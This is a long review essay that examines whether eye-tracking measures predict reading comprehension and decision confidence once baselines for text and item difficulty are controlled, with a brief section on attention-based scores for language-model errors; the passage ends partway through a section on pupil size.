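Suppose the student pauses on "parsimonious" for 600 milliseconds and later answers a question about the sentence incorrectly. The word may slow down nearly everyone. The student may be a slow reader who pauses on most long words. Or the student may have lost track of the argument at that point.

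A correlation between gaze and comprehension may reflect a property of the text, a lasting trait of the reader, or what happened when this person read this passage. Only the last is about whether the person understood the passage, but all three can link long looks to wrong answers, because hard texts and weak readers both produce more mistakes. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for programs that make predictions from eye movements, separates tasks about the reader from tasks about the reader and the text together.

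Researchers can narrow down the explanation by choosing the program's training data. If the data include other people reading the same text, the program can learn how often they got the question wrong and predict the same for a new reader. If the data include the same person reading other texts, the program can learn how good a reader that person is. Recognising the person may not be difficult, since *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of the available datasets, describes eye movements as highly idiosyncratic. The strictest test uses new readers reading new texts, and few studies have used it.

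### Predicting who reads well

Mézière and colleagues build on their own 2023 study, in which 79 undergraduates took three standard comprehension tests while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. The researchers then predicted the students' scores from reading speed, from eight gaze measures such as average fixation duration and the share of words skipped, or from both.

| Test | Variance explained by speed alone | By gaze alone | By both |
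|---|---|---|---|
| YARC: silent reading, with the text available during the questions | 6% | 21% | 29% |
| GORT: reading aloud, with no text during the questions | 13% | 39% | 42% |
| WRAT: supplying a missing word | 33% | 35% | 46% |

Gaze explained more of the variance than speed did on all three tests. However, these figures measure how well the formulas fit the same students the researchers used to make them. With so few students, eight columns of random numbers would explain about 10 percent of the variance on average.

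The researchers also left out one student at a time and measured how well data from the others predicted that student's result. The eight gaze measures predicted better than speed only on the GORT. On the other two tests, speed alone predicted better than the gaze measures, either by themselves or combined with speed. Smaller combinations of measures did predict better than speed on every test, but the researchers had picked them from 512 candidates using the same check, which favours combinations that did well by chance.

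No measure was among the best predictors for all three tests. Fast readers tended to do better on the YARC and the WRAT, but on the GORT, speed did not reliably improve the prediction once the gaze measures were included. In the best GORT formulas, a longer first fixation on each word predicted a higher score, and a longer average fixation predicted a lower one. These two measures are nearly the same, so their individual effects are hard to interpret. Part of the problem is that the tests' scores correlated with one another at only 0.57 to 0.62. If the tests rank readers differently, the same eye movements can't predict all the scores equally well.

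A more consistent result was that students who slowed down less for rare words scored higher on all three tests, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.49. This links the well-established effect of word rarity to a student's overall reading skill, but it doesn't show which passages the student understood.

The 2025 study shows how much of the link between gaze and comprehension can come from lasting differences between readers. Mézière and colleagues had 62 native English speakers read nine short stories of about 950 words each, adapted from work by writers such as H. G. Wells and O. Henry. Participants read the first three stories with no other task, then read the other six and retold each one from memory. The researchers divided each story into 163 to 250 small units of meaning and counted how many each person recalled. On average, participants recalled 28 percent of the units.

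Gaze on the first three stories explained 34 percent of the variance in how well people recalled the next three, while reading speed explained 10 percent. This time, gaze also predicted recall better than reading speed did for people whose data the researchers had left out when fitting the model.

But the readers never retold the first three stories, so their gaze on those stories can't show whether they understood the ones they did retell. That gaze must reflect something people carry from one story to the next, such as vocabulary, memory or diligence. Recall was also very stable across sets of stories, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

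Mézière and colleagues also predicted recall of the last three stories. Gaze on those stories explained 16 percent of the variance, and gaze and reading speed together explained 29 percent. Gaze and speed from the first three stories explained 26 percent, and those from the middle three explained 27 percent. Measuring people on the same stories therefore added only two or three percentage points over measuring them on different ones. This could happen even if gaze contains information about a particular story, because when the same people do well on every set, there is little story-by-story variation left to predict.

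Some effects also changed direction from one test to another. Fast readers recalled less of the stories but did better on the YARC and the WRAT. People who spent longer in total on each word recalled more but scored lower on the GORT. So whether slow reading is a sign of good or bad comprehension depends on what the reader has to do afterwards.

Southwell, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *What Eye Movements Reveal About Later Comprehension of Long Connected Texts*, found a similar link for longer texts. In three studies, 104, 130 and 147 people read either one text of 6,500 words or up to eight texts of about 1,000 words, then answered multiple-choice questions, in some cases about half an hour later. Formulas based on gaze predicted the scores of new readers, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.38 between predicted and actual scores. A formula from one study also predicted scores in the others.

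Southwell and colleagues call the link robust, and the transfer between studies supports them, but the link is modest. With a correlation of 0.37 and bell-shaped scores, the reader with the higher predicted score in a random pair would have the higher actual score about 62 percent of the time. As in the story study, each reader had one overall score, so the result is mostly about who understood more rather than what they understood.

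### Mindless reading

People sometimes reach the bottom of a page and realise they have taken in nothing, although their eyes moved along every line. This is called mindless reading, and it is probably the clearest everyday counterexample to the eye-mind hypothesis, because the gaze record contains fixations on the words even though the reader was thinking about something else.

Mindless reading does change eye movements in some ways. *Going Deep and Far*, by Caruso, Peacock and colleagues, reviews earlier work and reports that people whose minds wander make fewer and longer fixations and understand less. People who skim also make fewer fixations, but theirs are shorter than in normal reading. A long average fixation can therefore mean that the reader is working hard on a difficult passage or has stopped paying attention. A short one can mean fluent reading or skimming.

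This may partly explain why Southwell and colleagues found that readers with more and shorter fixations understood more. Many of the readers with few, long fixations may have let their attention drift. If so, part of what gaze predicts in these studies is whether people paid attention. Understanding a page requires attention, but an attentive reader can still misunderstand it.

Even an imperfect detector of mind wandering can be useful, because a false alarm only makes the reader spend a little time rereading. Caruso and colleagues describe a system by Mills and colleagues that monitored readers' gaze and prompted them to reread parts of the text when their minds seemed to have wandered. The system improved readers' comprehension.

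They are more cautious about a study in which D'Mello and colleagues predicted answers to factual questions with an AUROC close to 0.9. The timing of the questions depended on a mind-wandering detector. Readers may have responded by skimming for facts they might be tested on next, which would produce unusual eye movements and make the result a poor guide to ordinary reading.

### Questions about a particular page

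Southwell, Mills and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gaze-Based Predictive Models of Deep Reading Comprehension* that most of this research has tested whether people remember facts. They ask whether gaze also reflects deeper understanding, which requires readers to draw inferences. Caruso and colleagues had tested both memory for facts and inference in 2022. Each of their questions concerned one page, so they could compare a reader's answer with the reader's gaze on that page.

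The 147 students in the study read five ten-page texts on research methods. They answered multiple-choice questions about facts, such as what Occam's razor is. For the inference questions, they judged whether a statement that the text did not spell out was true or false. Students answered some questions right after reading the page, some after finishing the text, some after all five texts, and some at least a week later.

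The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 109 gaze features and tested it on students whose data were not used in training. They compared it with a version that used only how fast the student read the page, where the text came in the order, and how accurately the eye tracker was calibrated. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve.

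| Questions | Gaze and context | Context only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, right after the page | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Facts, a week or more later | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inferences, right after the page | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Inferences, a week or more later | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Gaze helped a little in all four cases. To test whether the program was only detecting how good each student was, Caruso and colleagues shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the pages that student had read, then trained the program again. A program that relied only on ability would have done just as well, because each student's total stayed the same. The models trained on the real answers did better than those trained on shuffled answers, except on questions asked at the end of each text, so ability alone doesn't explain the results for the other questions.

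Even with this check, the program's predictions could reflect how hard the questions were. Every student read the same texts, and the program's training data included other students' gaze records for each page. Pages with more words produce more fixations, so the program could have learned to identify some pages from the gaze record and to predict mistakes where the questions were hard. Caruso and colleagues note that their models did not include the difficulty of the texts or the questions.

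Two other results are reasons for caution. The gain from gaze over context was larger for answers given a week later than for those given right after the page, although a week of forgetting should weaken any link between an answer and whether the student understood while reading. The eye tracker's calibration error was also among the most useful features, about as useful as the time spent on each word. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people prone to mind wandering also keep their eyes less steady during calibration, which would make the error a sign of the student's state rather than the page's content.

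### How difficulty can pass for understanding

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and get 90 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones right. They look at the relevant sentence for a long time on 20 percent of the easy questions and 80 percent of the hard ones. Within each kind of question, how long they look is unrelated to whether they answer correctly.

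| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a long look | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) | 66 of 100 right (66%) |
| After a short look | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 12 of 20 right (60%) | 84 of 100 right (84%) |

Once we know which question a person is answering, the length of their look doesn't help predict whether they will be right. In the pooled data, people are right 84 percent of the time after a short look and 66 percent of the time after a long one, but this gap comes from differences between the questions, so it doesn't show that a long look is a sign of confusion.

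The pooled AUROC, 0.62, looks respectable too. A short look preceded 84 of the 150 right answers (56 percent), and a long look preceded 34 of the 50 wrong answers (68 percent). For a predictor with only two values, the AUROC is the average of these two shares.

An item-only baseline would expose the problem. Suppose a predictor ignores the looks and predicts a right answer on every easy question and a wrong answer on the rest. It correctly classifies 90 of the 150 right answers and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so its AUROC is (0.60 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.70, and adding the looks doesn't change it.

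Differences between readers can have the same effect as differences between questions. If weak readers look longer and make more mistakes than strong readers, a long look will predict mistakes without showing how a reader handled a particular passage. A convincing test therefore has to account for both the question and the reader. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) analyses a program's errors with a suitable method, mixed-effects modelling. This method estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, and it accounts for similarities between answers from the same person or about the same text.

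### Predicting a single answer

In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) reported the first large study to include an item-only baseline. They know of no earlier method for predicting comprehension from gaze that anyone had compared with such a baseline.

The data came from OneStop, in which 360 adult native English speakers read articles from the *Guardian*. After each paragraph, readers answered one multiple-choice question and could not go back to the text. The dataset has 486 questions and 19,440 answers. Half of the readers saw the question before the paragraph, and the other half read in the ordinary way.

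In ordinary reading, 81.2 percent of the answers were right, so a program that always predicted a right answer would be correct about 81 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Shubi and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the program correctly identifies and the share of wrong answers it correctly identifies. Always predicting "right" scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 50 percent.

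Their baseline was RoBERTa, a language model that receives the paragraph and the question but no gaze data. They compared it with three programs of their own that combine text and gaze, and with several earlier ones. The table gives results for ordinary reading.

| Program | New texts | New readers | Both new | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 54.8 | 63.1 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Text and gaze (MAG-QEye, the best overall) | 54.8 | 64.1 | 53.8 | 59.2 |
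| Gaze only (averages over the paragraph) | 53.3 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Gaze only (sequence of fixations) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

Adding gaze raised the overall score from 58.7 to 59.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. The text-only program did much better with new readers than with new texts. With new readers, it had seen other people's answers to the same questions and could learn which questions were hard. Without the text-only result for comparison, a program that combined text and gaze would have seemed to predict comprehension reasonably well, at 64.1.

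Only two of the 64 comparisons with the text-only baseline showed a significant gain, about as many as chance might produce. MAG-QEye beat the baseline by one point with new readers, and another program beat it by two points when the text was new and readers had seen the question first.

Shubi and colleagues found better evidence that gaze helps when they switched to predicting which of the four answers a reader would choose. Guessing scores 25 percent. On new texts in ordinary reading, the text-only program scored 25.3 percent, and the programs with gaze scored between 27.9 and 29.4 percent, all significantly better than the text-only program. Of the three wrong answers in OneStop, one reflects a misunderstanding of the right part of the paragraph, another refers to a different part, and the third has no support in the text. Gaze may hint at which part of the paragraph a reader took in.

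The hint is faint, and it may partly reflect the text rather than the reader. When a text is new, the program has no information about how hard the question is, but it may be able to infer this if the paragraph slows readers down. Gaze would then measure the paragraph's difficulty, as in the worked example, without showing how this reader differed from others who read it. For new readers of familiar texts, where the program already had other people's answers to the same questions, no program that used gaze did better than one that used the text alone.

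Gaze may still help show whether a reader understood. One multiple-choice question is a noisy measure of understanding, and no predictor could foresee every lucky guess or slip. Wrong answers are also scarce. Shubi and colleagues leave open whether the eye movements lack the necessary information or the programs have failed to find it.

### Results since 2025

EyeBench, which the same laboratory helped build, repeats this kind of comparison with more programs and datasets. It tests programs on new readers, new texts, or both. The table below gives AUROCs from its published results, multiplied by 100. SB-SAT and PoTeC are two smaller datasets of people reading and answering questions. The gaze-only program, AhnCNN, is a neural network that receives the position and duration of each fixation and the size of the pupil.

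| What the program predicts | Text only | Gaze only (AhnCNN) | Best program with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer, OneStop | 61.1 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Right or wrong answer, SB-SAT | 55.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, PoTeC | 56.3 | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| Whether the reader has dyslexia | 50.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

On OneStop, the best program with gaze beat the text alone by 1.8 points. Programs that used only gaze scored between about 50 and 53. The best score, 62.9, is close to the 62 in the worked example, where gaze contained no information about the reader. An AUROC of that size therefore proves little without a baseline, though this doesn't mean that gaze was uninformative in EyeBench.

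AhnCNN was no better than guessing at whether someone had answered a question correctly, but it detected dyslexia with an AUROC of 83.4. The text alone was useless for detecting dyslexia, as expected. So the poor results for comprehension aren't simply due to bad eye trackers or a program that can't learn from gaze. Dyslexia is a lasting trait that affects reading on every line, whereas misunderstanding a paragraph may depend on one phrase.

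Gaze can also show a reader's goal. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* reports that a program can distinguish people looking for specific information from people reading for general understanding, often long before they finish the text.

The effect of familiar questions is even clearer in SB-SAT, which has 95 readers but only 20 questions. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, the text-only program had an AUROC of 67.1 with new readers, well above chance, because it had already seen the questions. With new texts, its AUROC was 43.7, slightly worse than guessing. EyeBench's version of MAG-QEye, which adds gaze to the text, scored almost the same, with 65.6 for new readers and 44.8 for new texts. On PoTeC, it scored 63.7 with new readers and 48.7 with new texts, according to EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results. The figures for new readers alone would have made both programs look moderately good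 at judging comprehension.

The most recent attempt, *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026), trained a model small enough to run on a phone or an e-reader. The model used the sequence of fixations in OneStop and the length and frequency of each fixated word. Its AUROC was 0.529 on new texts, 0.554 with new readers, and 0.520 when both were new, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

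LEXIC was reliably better than AhnCNN on new texts and with new readers, but not when both were new. Lee and colleagues did not run a text-only baseline on their own splits. LEXIC scored 0.542 pooled over all three tests, below the 0.611 that EyeBench reports for the text alone.

The word features may have helped partly by identifying the text. Adding them raised the AUROC by 3.3 points with new readers but by only 0.9 on new texts. If word length and frequency mainly helped the program interpret a pause, they should have helped with new texts as well. Adding surprisal, which predicts how long people look at words, made no reliable difference to predicting whether they understood.

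Lee and colleagues also calibrated LEXIC's output, which reduced the average gap between its probabilities and the actual rate of right answers from about 0.27 to between 0.02 and 0.05. But a program could be calibrated this well by giving every answer a probability of 0.81, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What a score built on model attention has to beat

Scores built on a model's attention weights can fail in the same way. One common measure is entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. If a head spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens, the entropy is the natural logarithm of *n*, so it rises with the length of the question, from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000.

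If longer questions are also harder, high entropy will predict wrong answers even for a head that always spreads its attention evenly, because even attention has higher entropy over more tokens. Someone who pooled questions of different lengths could conclude that scattered attention is a sign of confusion, when token count would have predicted the errors just as well.

An attention score used to predict a language model's errors or measure its confidence should therefore have to beat an item-only baseline. This baseline should use everything available without looking inside the model, such as the question's length, topic and wording, and how often other models get similar questions wrong.

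The comparison also has to use new items. In OneStop, Shubi and colleagues put all the paragraphs of an article in either the training set or the test set, so that a program could not benefit from having seen a related paragraph. For a language model, all questions that share a source document or a template should likewise go in the same set. Otherwise the attention score may merely identify a familiar type of question.

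An attention score should also predict accuracy among the answers of a single model. If a large model has a different attention pattern from a small one and makes fewer mistakes, attention will seem to predict accuracy when their answers are pooled. Similarly, eye movements typical of good readers could predict comprehension across a group without showing whether a reader understood a particular passage.

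Unlike a person's eye movements, the attention weights that a standard text-generating model computes over a question before it starts answering are the same on every reading. They therefore can't explain why the model answers the question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. At most, they can show that the model tends to get this kind of question wrong.

Researchers can have the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compare its attention while it writes right and wrong answers. This keeps the question's difficulty the same. It is nearly impossible to do this with a person, because someone who reads a paragraph a second time remembers the first reading.

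## Whether gaze reveals how confident a person is

Researchers can compare gaze with confidence more easily than with understanding, because they can ask people how sure they are. If eye movements predict the answers, an eye tracker could estimate confidence when nobody can stop to ask, such as during surgery or air traffic control. Even an accurate estimate would be of little use if people's confidence were a poor guide to whether they were right.

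### Average confidence, bias and resolution

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each answer ten questions, get six right, and rate their confidence in every answer.

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% | +20 points |
| Ben | 90% | 65% | 80% | +20 points |
| Cara | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Bias is average confidence minus accuracy. Ana and Ben are both overconfident by 20 points, while Cara has no bias. Resolution, which AUROC measures, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Only Ben's ratings have any. A teacher could find all of Ben's mistakes by checking the four answers he was least sure about, but Cara's ratings would not help the teacher find hers.

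Gaze could reveal one of these without the others. If confident people move their eyes differently from hesitant ones, gaze might show that Ana is more confident than Cara, but not which of Ben's answers to check. A measure that tracked Ben's confidence from one answer to the next would help find his mistakes, but only because he tends to be less confident when he is wrong. If someone's confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, the same measure could track it accurately without helping to find their mistakes.

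### Looking back and forth between two options

Much of the evidence comes from people choosing between snacks. These choices have no objectively right answer, so researchers first ask people how much they value each snack and then check whether people choose the one they valued more.

Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, had people choose between options, rate their confidence, and later face the same choices again. People changed their minds more often about choices they had made with low confidence, especially if their confidence ratings were generally accurate. Their confident choices also contained fewer contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gaze correlated with people's uncertainty but did not directly affect whether they changed their minds. Any connection between gaze and later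 changes of mind is therefore probably indirect, through confidence.

The same laboratory repeated the gaze result in more detail in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020). Thirty-one hungry people chose between snacks, and another 32 chose between two circles of dots. In some blocks, people picked the snack they wanted or the circle with more dots. In others, they picked the snack they wanted to avoid or the circle with fewer dots. In all four conditions, people were less confident in a choice when they had switched their gaze between the options more often while making it.

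Hard choices could cause both more gaze switching and lower confidence, so Sepulveda and colleagues included response time and the difference between the options in their regression. Switching still predicted lower confidence, though in the snack experiment the evidence for it was much weaker than for response time (*z*-scores of about −2.5 and −7).

The snack result could still reflect difficulty that the controls missed. People's valuations shift from day to day and even minute to minute, so two snacks with different ratings may feel equally good at the moment of choice. The dots experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers know exactly how many dots are in each circle. The link with switching was stronger there, with *z*-scores of −4.4 and −5.2, so imprecise ratings can't fully explain the link.

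### When people switch

Cos, Senel and colleagues (2025) report in *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* that the timing of the switches also matters. They tested 42 people on four versions of a task with deliberately odd questions, such as whether they would rather have a nightmare about an evil clown or a witch. Two pictures appeared for four seconds. In the main version, the pictures then vanished, leaving empty frames, and people had up to four seconds to choose. Afterwards they rated their confidence and how complex, interesting and rewarding the choice was.

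People kept looking between the empty frames, as if this helped them remember the pictures. The table shows how switching related to confidence in the main version and in one where the pictures stayed on the screen.

| Period | Pictures removed (22 people) | Pictures kept (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the pictures, before the signal to choose | No reliable link (p = .17) | No reliable link (p = .26) |
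| From the signal to the choice | More switching, lower confidence (p < .001) | Same direction (p = .07) |
| After the choice | More switching, higher confidence (p < .001) | Same direction (p = .08) |

Counting gaze switches over the whole trial would therefore mix two opposite effects. Cos and colleagues suggest that people who switch their gaze after a choice are double-checking.

Differences in decision time could produce both effects in the table, even if confidence doesn't change how people move their eyes. Suppose people switch their gaze once a second throughout the four seconds, and decide in half a second when they are confident and in three seconds when they are not. A confident person would then average 0.5 switches before the choice and 3.5 after it, while an unconfident person would average 3 before and 1 after.

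Cos and colleagues also analysed the number of switches per second, which should remove this problem, and report very similar results. But their averages for the period before the choice are hard to reconcile. People made about 1.5 switches in an average of 1.4 seconds, or roughly one per second, but the paper gives a rate of about 0.25 per second. An average of rates can differ from a ratio of averages, but a fourfold gap is a reason to repeat the analysis with decision time in the regression.

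The control for difficulty is the complexity rating, which people gave after choosing, along with their confidence rating. This is a weaker control than a count of dots, because feeling unsure may have led people to rate the choice as complex.

Where people looked was also informative. In the main version, people who looked longer at the chosen picture's location before choosing were more confident, with an average correlation of 0.16. Decision time alone did better, at −0.26. Cos and colleagues compared three formulas for predicting confidence from looking times, and the best in all four versions of the task was

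confidence = *a* + *b* × (time on chosen option − time on other option) + *c* / (total time)

With *b* and *c* positive, people are more confident when they look more at the option they choose and when they decide quickly. Decision speed can be measured fairly well without an eye tracker, so response time is the natural baseline for any gaze measure of confidence, much as question difficulty is for gaze measures of comprehension. People also seem to treat taking longer as a reason for doubt, even when it hasn't made them less accurate, so response time may be a cause of confidence as well as a sign of it.

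### Attentional effort

Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) appear to find the opposite in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, where they link high confidence to more even attention to both options. Their 33 participants each rated 64 foods twice, then made up to 240 choices between pairs of the foods and rated their confidence in each choice.

Their main result depends on a quantity they call attentional effort, written θ. In their model, the support for a food is

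*S* = *g* × *v* + (1 − *g*) × θ × *v*

where *v* is how much the person values the food and *g* is the share of time they spend looking at it. The first part comes from the time when the person is looking at the food, and the second from the time when they are looking at the other one. If θ is 1, a food counts as much when the person is looking away from it as when they are looking at it. If θ is 0, it counts for nothing while they look away.

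For example, suppose someone values an apple at 6 and a biscuit at 5, and looks at the apple for 40 percent of the time and the biscuit for 60 percent.

| θ | Support for the apple | Support for the biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The apple has a clear lead with full effort, but with no effort the biscuit is ahead just because the person looked at it longer. The two supports then drive a noisy race, and the person chooses whichever option reaches a threshold first.

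Confidence was higher on trials with a higher θ, with a correlation of 0.54. When Brus and colleagues applied the model to the data from 28 people in Folke's first experiment, the correlation was 0.47. They conclude that people can sense how evenly they considered the options and take this into account when they judge their confidence.

But an eye tracker doesn't record θ, and in the example the gaze record is the same in all three rows. Brus and colleagues had to infer θ from how people's choices and response times related to their ratings and gaze. They fitted it together with the confidence reports, so the estimate for each trial already draws on the confidence the person reported on that trial. The correlation of 0.54 is between two parts of the fitted model, and doesn't show that anyone could infer a person's confidence from their gaze.

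Confidence was more closely related to a second quantity in the model, the speed at which evidence builds up, than to θ. That speed has little to do with where people look, and its correlation with confidence was 0.87 in the study's own data and 0.70 in Folke's.

### Why the signs differ

The difference in controls doesn't explain why switching goes with low confidence and attentional effort with high confidence.

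| Study | Measure | Link with confidence | Control for difficulty | Control for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepulveda and colleagues | Gaze switches | Negative | Difference in value or number of dots | Response time in the regression |
| Cos and colleagues | Gaze switches before the choice | Negative | Rated complexity | Switches per second |
| Brus and colleagues | Attentional effort, θ | Positive | Difference in value, in the model | Response time, in the model |

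All three studies account for difficulty and time in some way. The signs differ because the studies measure different things. Brus and colleagues' equation includes gaze only as a share of looking time and leaves out the number of switches, so someone who looks at each food once can have the same *g* and θ as someone who looks back and forth ten times.

Folke's data are the best evidence that the results are compatible. Sepulveda and colleagues describe their negative link between confidence and gaze switching as a replication of Folke's finding, and Brus and colleagues found their positive link between confidence and θ in data from Folke's study. Both patterns can evidently occur in the same set of choices.

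They may have a common cause. Brus and colleagues think θ depends partly on working memory, because a person has to remember the food they aren't looking at. Someone who remembers it well has less need to look back, and so would have a high θ, few switches and high confidence. Comparing θ with the number of switches on each trial would test this idea, as long as the researchers estimated θ without using the confidence ratings.

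### What confidence leaves out

Even a perfect measure of confidence would be an imperfect guide to the quality of these choices. Brus and colleagues used the two rounds of ratings to measure how stable each person's opinion of each food was. They then tested what affected confidence and what affected consistency, which is whether people chose the food they had rated higher on average. The two columns come from different kinds of regression, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

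| | Effect on consistency | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference in value between the foods | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Less stable ratings of the foods | −0.15 | 0.01 (not reliable) |
| Higher combined value of the foods | 0.01 (not reliable) | 0.28 |

When people's opinions of the foods were unstable, their choices were less consistent, but they were no less confident. They were also more confident when choosing between two foods they loved, although their choices were no more consistent. Both patterns lower resolution, which is how well confidence tracks consistency.

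Sepulveda and colleagues found that the effect of the options' combined value on confidence depends on the task. When people had to pick the snack they wanted to avoid, they were more confident if both snacks were unappealing. Likewise, people choosing the circle with fewer dots were more confident when both circles had few. So confidence seems to grow with the amount of whatever people are looking for, not only with the difference between the options.

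### Better perception with worse confidence

In a small experiment, Schurger, Kim and Cohen (2015) found that gaze can relate to accuracy and resolution in opposite directions (*Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*). Students tried to keep their eyes still while they viewed faint drawings of faces and houses. Each drawing was in two colours, and the researchers swapped the colours between the left and right eyes so that the outlines tended to cancel out. The students decided whether each drawing was a face or a house, then bet 5 or 20 cents that they were right.

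At the second-lowest of four contrast levels, the seven students with usable eye-tracking data saw enough to be right 68 percent of the time. But they were not reliably more likely to bet high when they were right, so they could not tell when they had seen something.

Schurger and colleagues then separated trials with steady gaze from trials on which it wavered, usually by less than one degree. At this contrast level, unsteady gaze had a different relationship with each of three measures:

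- Accuracy was higher, with a correlation of about 0.2.
- Average confidence was about the same. Students bet high on 37 percent of unsteady trials and 41 percent of steady ones, which is not a significant difference.
- Bets were less likely to be good ones, meaning high when the student was right or low when the student was wrong. The correlation was −0.27.

Part of the last result is automatic. Suppose a student bets high on a random 40 percent of trials and low on the rest. If the student is right half the time, 50 percent of the bets are good (high when right, low when wrong). If accuracy rises to 70 percent, only 46 percent are good, because most of the extra right answers come with low bets. Schurger and colleagues simulated this effect and found that it shifted the correlation by only about −0.04.

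The result is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. Each student saw 24 drawings at this contrast level and held a steady gaze on only about 30 percent of them, or about seven. The effect did not appear at the other contrast levels. Small eye movements may also have disrupted the colour trick and made the outlines easier to see, which would not happen in ordinary vision. This kind of tracker can also record a change in pupil size as a small eye movement, although the researchers found no difference in pupil size between steady and unsteady trials. I don't expect the pattern to hold generally, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that a gaze measure associated with better answers must also be associated with better judgement about those answers.

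### Telling people apart

A gaze measure that tracks confidence from one answer to the next may not be useful for comparing people. In *Eye-tracking as a lens into meta-reasoning*, Dhengre, Ackerman and Rothrock (2025) had 54 university students solve geometry problems while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The best model for predicting confidence included gaze. Average pupil size and the number of visits to parts of the problem each helped predict both success and confidence, beyond what the other predictors explained.

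Across individuals, the eye-tracking measures identified the more successful students but did not reliably identify those who were more confident or had better resolution. In the earlier example, such measures might show that a student has reached a harder problem and become less sure, but not whether the student is Ana, whose confidence doesn't help in finding her mistakes, or Ben, whose confidence does.

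Dhengre and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could be useful where asking for confidence ratings is impractical. That is reasonable for estimating how confident someone is on particular problems. But to learn whether that confidence is trustworthy, a researcher still needs the person's ratings and a record of which answers were right.

There may be an exception in early childhood. *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring* (2024) reports that how toddlers look around while deciding is related to how well they later tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers considered how often toddlers looked from one option to the other and how long they took to respond. This link is about how an ability develops, so it doesn't imply that gaze can be used to measure how well adults tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

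Vachon and Tremblay's *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making* found an even larger gap between comparing decisions and comparing people. It analysed almost 10,000 decisions from a simulation of radar operators' work, in which people classified aircraft by how threatening they were.

| Variance explained by eye tracking | Decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Across classifications | 77.9% | Failed to predict it |
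| Across people | 69.2% | 45.9% |

The 77.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, because longer decisions contain more fixations and longer paths of eye movements, so measures like these can predict decision time almost by definition. Their failure to predict accuracy matters more, because the researchers had enough classifications that they should have detected even a modest effect. The figures across people come from far fewer data points, so they are more likely to include chance patterns.

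Vachon and Tremblay predicted decision time and accuracy, not confidence. But people tend to be less confident when they decide slowly, so a measure that tracks decision time will probably also track confidence to some extent. Even so, it might not show which aircraft the person had misjudged.

### Gaze after a decision

People also express confidence by where they look after making a decision. *Post-Decision Gaze Reflects Implicit Confidence in Decisions* reports three virtual reality experiments, two of them preregistered, with a total of 115 participants. Participants learned from experience where a target was likely to appear and decided where it would appear next. They then tended to look towards the place they had chosen, and their gaze matched their choice more closely when it was more likely to be right.

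In this task, gaze behaved somewhat like an unprompted confidence rating. Its correlation with people's actual ratings was significant but modest, and the ratings were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Gaze had the advantage of being a more immediate guide to the current trial, whereas people's ratings depended partly on those they had given on earlier trials.

When the outcome was more uncertain, people more often chose one place and looked towards another. The researchers describe this as hedging, because someone who looks at the alternative is ready if the target appears there. In the study by Cos and colleagues, looking away from the chosen picture after the decision was associated with higher confidence. The tasks could explain the difference, since the target in virtual reality had yet to appear, while the people choosing between the clown and the witch had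 nothing left to prepare for. A look at the rejected option can therefore accompany either uncertainty or confidence.

Researchers also can't easily tell when a decision is over. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* argues that people often commit to an option before they respond, so some of the gaze that researchers treat as leading up to a choice may come after it.

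### Pupil size

Eye trackers also measure the pupil, which widens in dim light and with mental effort and arousal. Researchers study it as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, a small part of the brainstem that releases noradrenaline and may help people monitor their own performance.

In *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes*, Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues (2026) tested 60 young adults on mental rotation, visual perception and working memory, using pictures of shapes built from cubes. Two seconds after each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In all three tasks, their pupils were larger while they gave high ratings than while they gave low ones.

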